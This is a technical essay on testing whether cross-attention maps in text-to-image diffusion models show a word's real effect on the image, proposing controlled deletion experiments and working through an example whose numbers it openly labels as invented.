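Attend-and-Excite clearly makes more of the requested objects appear. This is better evidence than a correlation because the method intervenes during generation. But it changes the latent, not the attention weights, and the changed latent also passes through the network's convolutions and self-attention. These could produce the missing object without help from the higher cross-attention. A different latent can also help without any edit to attention. With at most five restarts, HEaD+ matched Attend-and-Excite on prompts with three objects, though it fell well short on four and five.

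Two more runs would distinguish between these explanations. The first would keep the changed latent but restore the original attention weights. If the frog still appeared, the extra attention was not necessary to produce it. The second would keep the original latent but insert the higher attention weights. If a frog appeared, the higher weights alone were enough to produce it.

Attend-and-Excite also shows a limit of ordinary cross-attention maps. When Stable Diffusion left out the frog, the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. Chefer and colleagues argue that correcting such failures makes cross-attention usable as an explanation again. However, their method forces every subject's map to have a strong peak, so a peak in a corrected map is partly a product of the method. It is weaker evidence of the word's effect on the image than a peak that arose without the method.

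Other experiments edit the attention layers. Prompt-to-Prompt copied attention weights from one run to another, which preserved the image's layout. *Patch Explorer* (2025), an interactive tool, lets users alter individual heads at chosen steps, for example to add a unicorn's horn to a horse. Wu and Summa suppressed the tokens with the most attention, which altered the picture but barely affected its match with the prompt.

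A successful edit of this kind proves that the edited part can change the picture, but it doesn't prove that the part was responsible for the original. It also doesn't validate a map averaged over all heads, because the edit left most of them alone. And the edit may work through something the map omits, such as a head's output-value circuit, which turns a text vector into a change in the image features. Bae, Jo and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that this circuit encodes concepts in a few directions.

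### Comparisons between methods

Two literature searches found no study that compared attention, gradient and perturbation maps on the same generated images, though one may exist. The closest studies made only part of this comparison. Kong and colleagues compared DAAM with their information maps and checked both against word deletion, but they used photographs and included no gradient method. The tests of DF-RISE and DF-CAM covered perturbation and gradient methods but no attention map. *ConceptAttention* tested attention and gradient methods, but mostly on different networks, and it checked them only against object outlines.

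A fair comparison would use one generator, the same prompts and seeds, and the same target for every method. It would also give every map the same area, because a larger map covers more of any change. DAAM could produce the attention map, and forward-mode differentiation could produce the gradient map by computing how each region would respond if the word became slightly stronger.

If the perturbation map is made by deleting the word and the test also deletes the word, the map already shows the result that the test measures. The experimenter could instead make the map by replacing "dog" with several other nouns and use deletion only for the test. This would still favour perturbation somewhat, because replacing and deleting a word have similar effects. A second test that weakened the word's vector by a few per cent would favour gradients, so doing well on both tests would be stronger evidence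 for a method than doing well on one.

### A procedure for one map

Someone with a single map to judge can do without such a study. The following test requires access to the generator's attention layers and a fixed seed:

1. Choose the heads, layers, steps and threshold for the map before looking at any results.
2. Generate the picture, and store the map and the latent from every step.
3. Remove the word and generate again with the same seed. If the sampler adds fresh noise, reuse the same noise.
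4. Divide both pictures into a grid and measure the average difference in colour in each cell.
5. Make a few edits to the wording that should not matter. Count a cell as changed only if its difference exceeds 95 per cent of the differences that these edits cause.
6. Repeat everything with at least 20 seeds.
7. Score the map against the changed cells, and score several control maps in the same way.

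The first step guards against tuning the map to the test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that optimising a classifier's explanation for the insertion test can produce top scores through computations that the original image does not support. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best is a milder version of the same mistake.

The simplest control is a random map with the same area as the original and a similar shape, made by shifting or mirroring the original. Randomly scattered cells are too weak a control because real changes usually form connected patches. The map for the same word, such as "dog", from another seed is a stricter control because it reflects where the generator usually puts a dog.

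The other essential control is a map from a network with randomised weights. For classifiers, this tests whether the map depends on what the network learned. A fully randomised generator would produce only noise, with no dog to locate, so the experimenter can instead feed the stored latents from the original run to a randomised copy of the network and record its attention. If the copy's map also outlines the dog, the outline comes from shapes already in the latents rather than from a learned connection with the word.

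With 20 seeds, the original pictures, the deletions and one harmless edit together require 60 generations. The randomised network adds about 20 more. At four seconds per generation, the whole test takes between five and six minutes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user enters the prompt "beach, sunset, dog" and wants to test the map for "dog". Deleting "dog" leaves a normal prompt and, if the text encoder is CLIP, doesn't change the vectors for "beach" and "sunset".

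The user divides the picture into 100 cells. The map covers 20 of them, the dog occupies 22, and 17 cells are in both. The IoU is 17 divided by 25, or 0.68, which would count as a good result in most papers.

After the deletion, 50 cells change, and 18 of them are in the map. The map therefore covers 36 per cent of the changed cells, and its IoU with them is 18/52, or 0.35. The table compares the map with three controls.

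| Map | Cells | Changed cells included | Share of the map that changed | Share of the change captured | IoU with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, "dog" | 20 | 18 | 90% | 36% | 0.35 |
| Outline of the dog | 22 | 20 | 91% | 40% | 0.38 |
| Randomised network | 20 | 11 | 55% | 22% | 0.19 |
| Random cells, on average | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 0.17 |

The map does much better than a random one. Nine out of ten of its cells changed, and the result depends on the network's trained weights. But the outline of the dog, which any object detector could supply, does just as well. On this evidence, the map shows where the dog is but gives no further information about the word's effect.

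One picture is not enough to establish this. Suppose that over 20 seeds, the share of the map that changed exceeds the share for a shifted copy by 35 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is then about 2.7 points, so the map reliably does better than chance. The same calculation is needed for the difference between the map and the dog's outline, to show whether the map adds anything beyond the outline.

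### Explaining the changes outside the map

The change includes 32 cells that the map leaves out. The map may omit most of the word's influence, but there are several other explanations, and each can be tested separately.

Part of the gap comes from the map's size. A map of 20 cells cannot capture more than 40 per cent of a change that covers 50, and its IoU cannot exceed 0.40. The scores of 36 per cent and 0.35 are close to these limits. To remove the effect of size, the user can lower the threshold until the map also covers 50 cells. If this larger map contains 30 changed cells, then 12 of the 30 cells it added changed, or 40 per cent. That is the same rate as in the whole area outside the original map, where 32 of 80 cells changed. The map's fainter areas would then be no better than random guesses at where the image changed, and the map's small size would not be the only problem.

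The word "dog" may have affected the rest of the picture. A dog casts a shadow and leaves footprints, and the generator may associate dogs with a certain kind of beach. If so, similar changes should appear with other seeds. For example, footprints should disappear whenever the dog does.

Alternatively, the deletion may have rearranged the scene, as any small change of wording can. Such changes should vary from seed to seed. Another check is to replace "dog" with "cat". If the clouds move just as much when an animal remains, their movement is little evidence of an effect specific to the word "dog".

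Finally, the word may have acted through a token that the map does not cover, such as CLIP's end-of-prompt token, which also changes when the user deletes the word. To separate this effect from that of the "dog" token itself, the user can keep the full prompt but set the "dog" token's value vector to zero in every cross-attention layer. The "dog" token then still receives attention but contributes nothing, while the end-of-prompt token is unchanged.

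Suppose this edit changes only 24 cells, 17 of them in the map. The IoU between the map and the changed cells rises to 17/27, or 0.63. The map would then be a fairly good guide to what the "dog" token contributed, but it would poorly predict what would happen if the user left the word out of the prompt.
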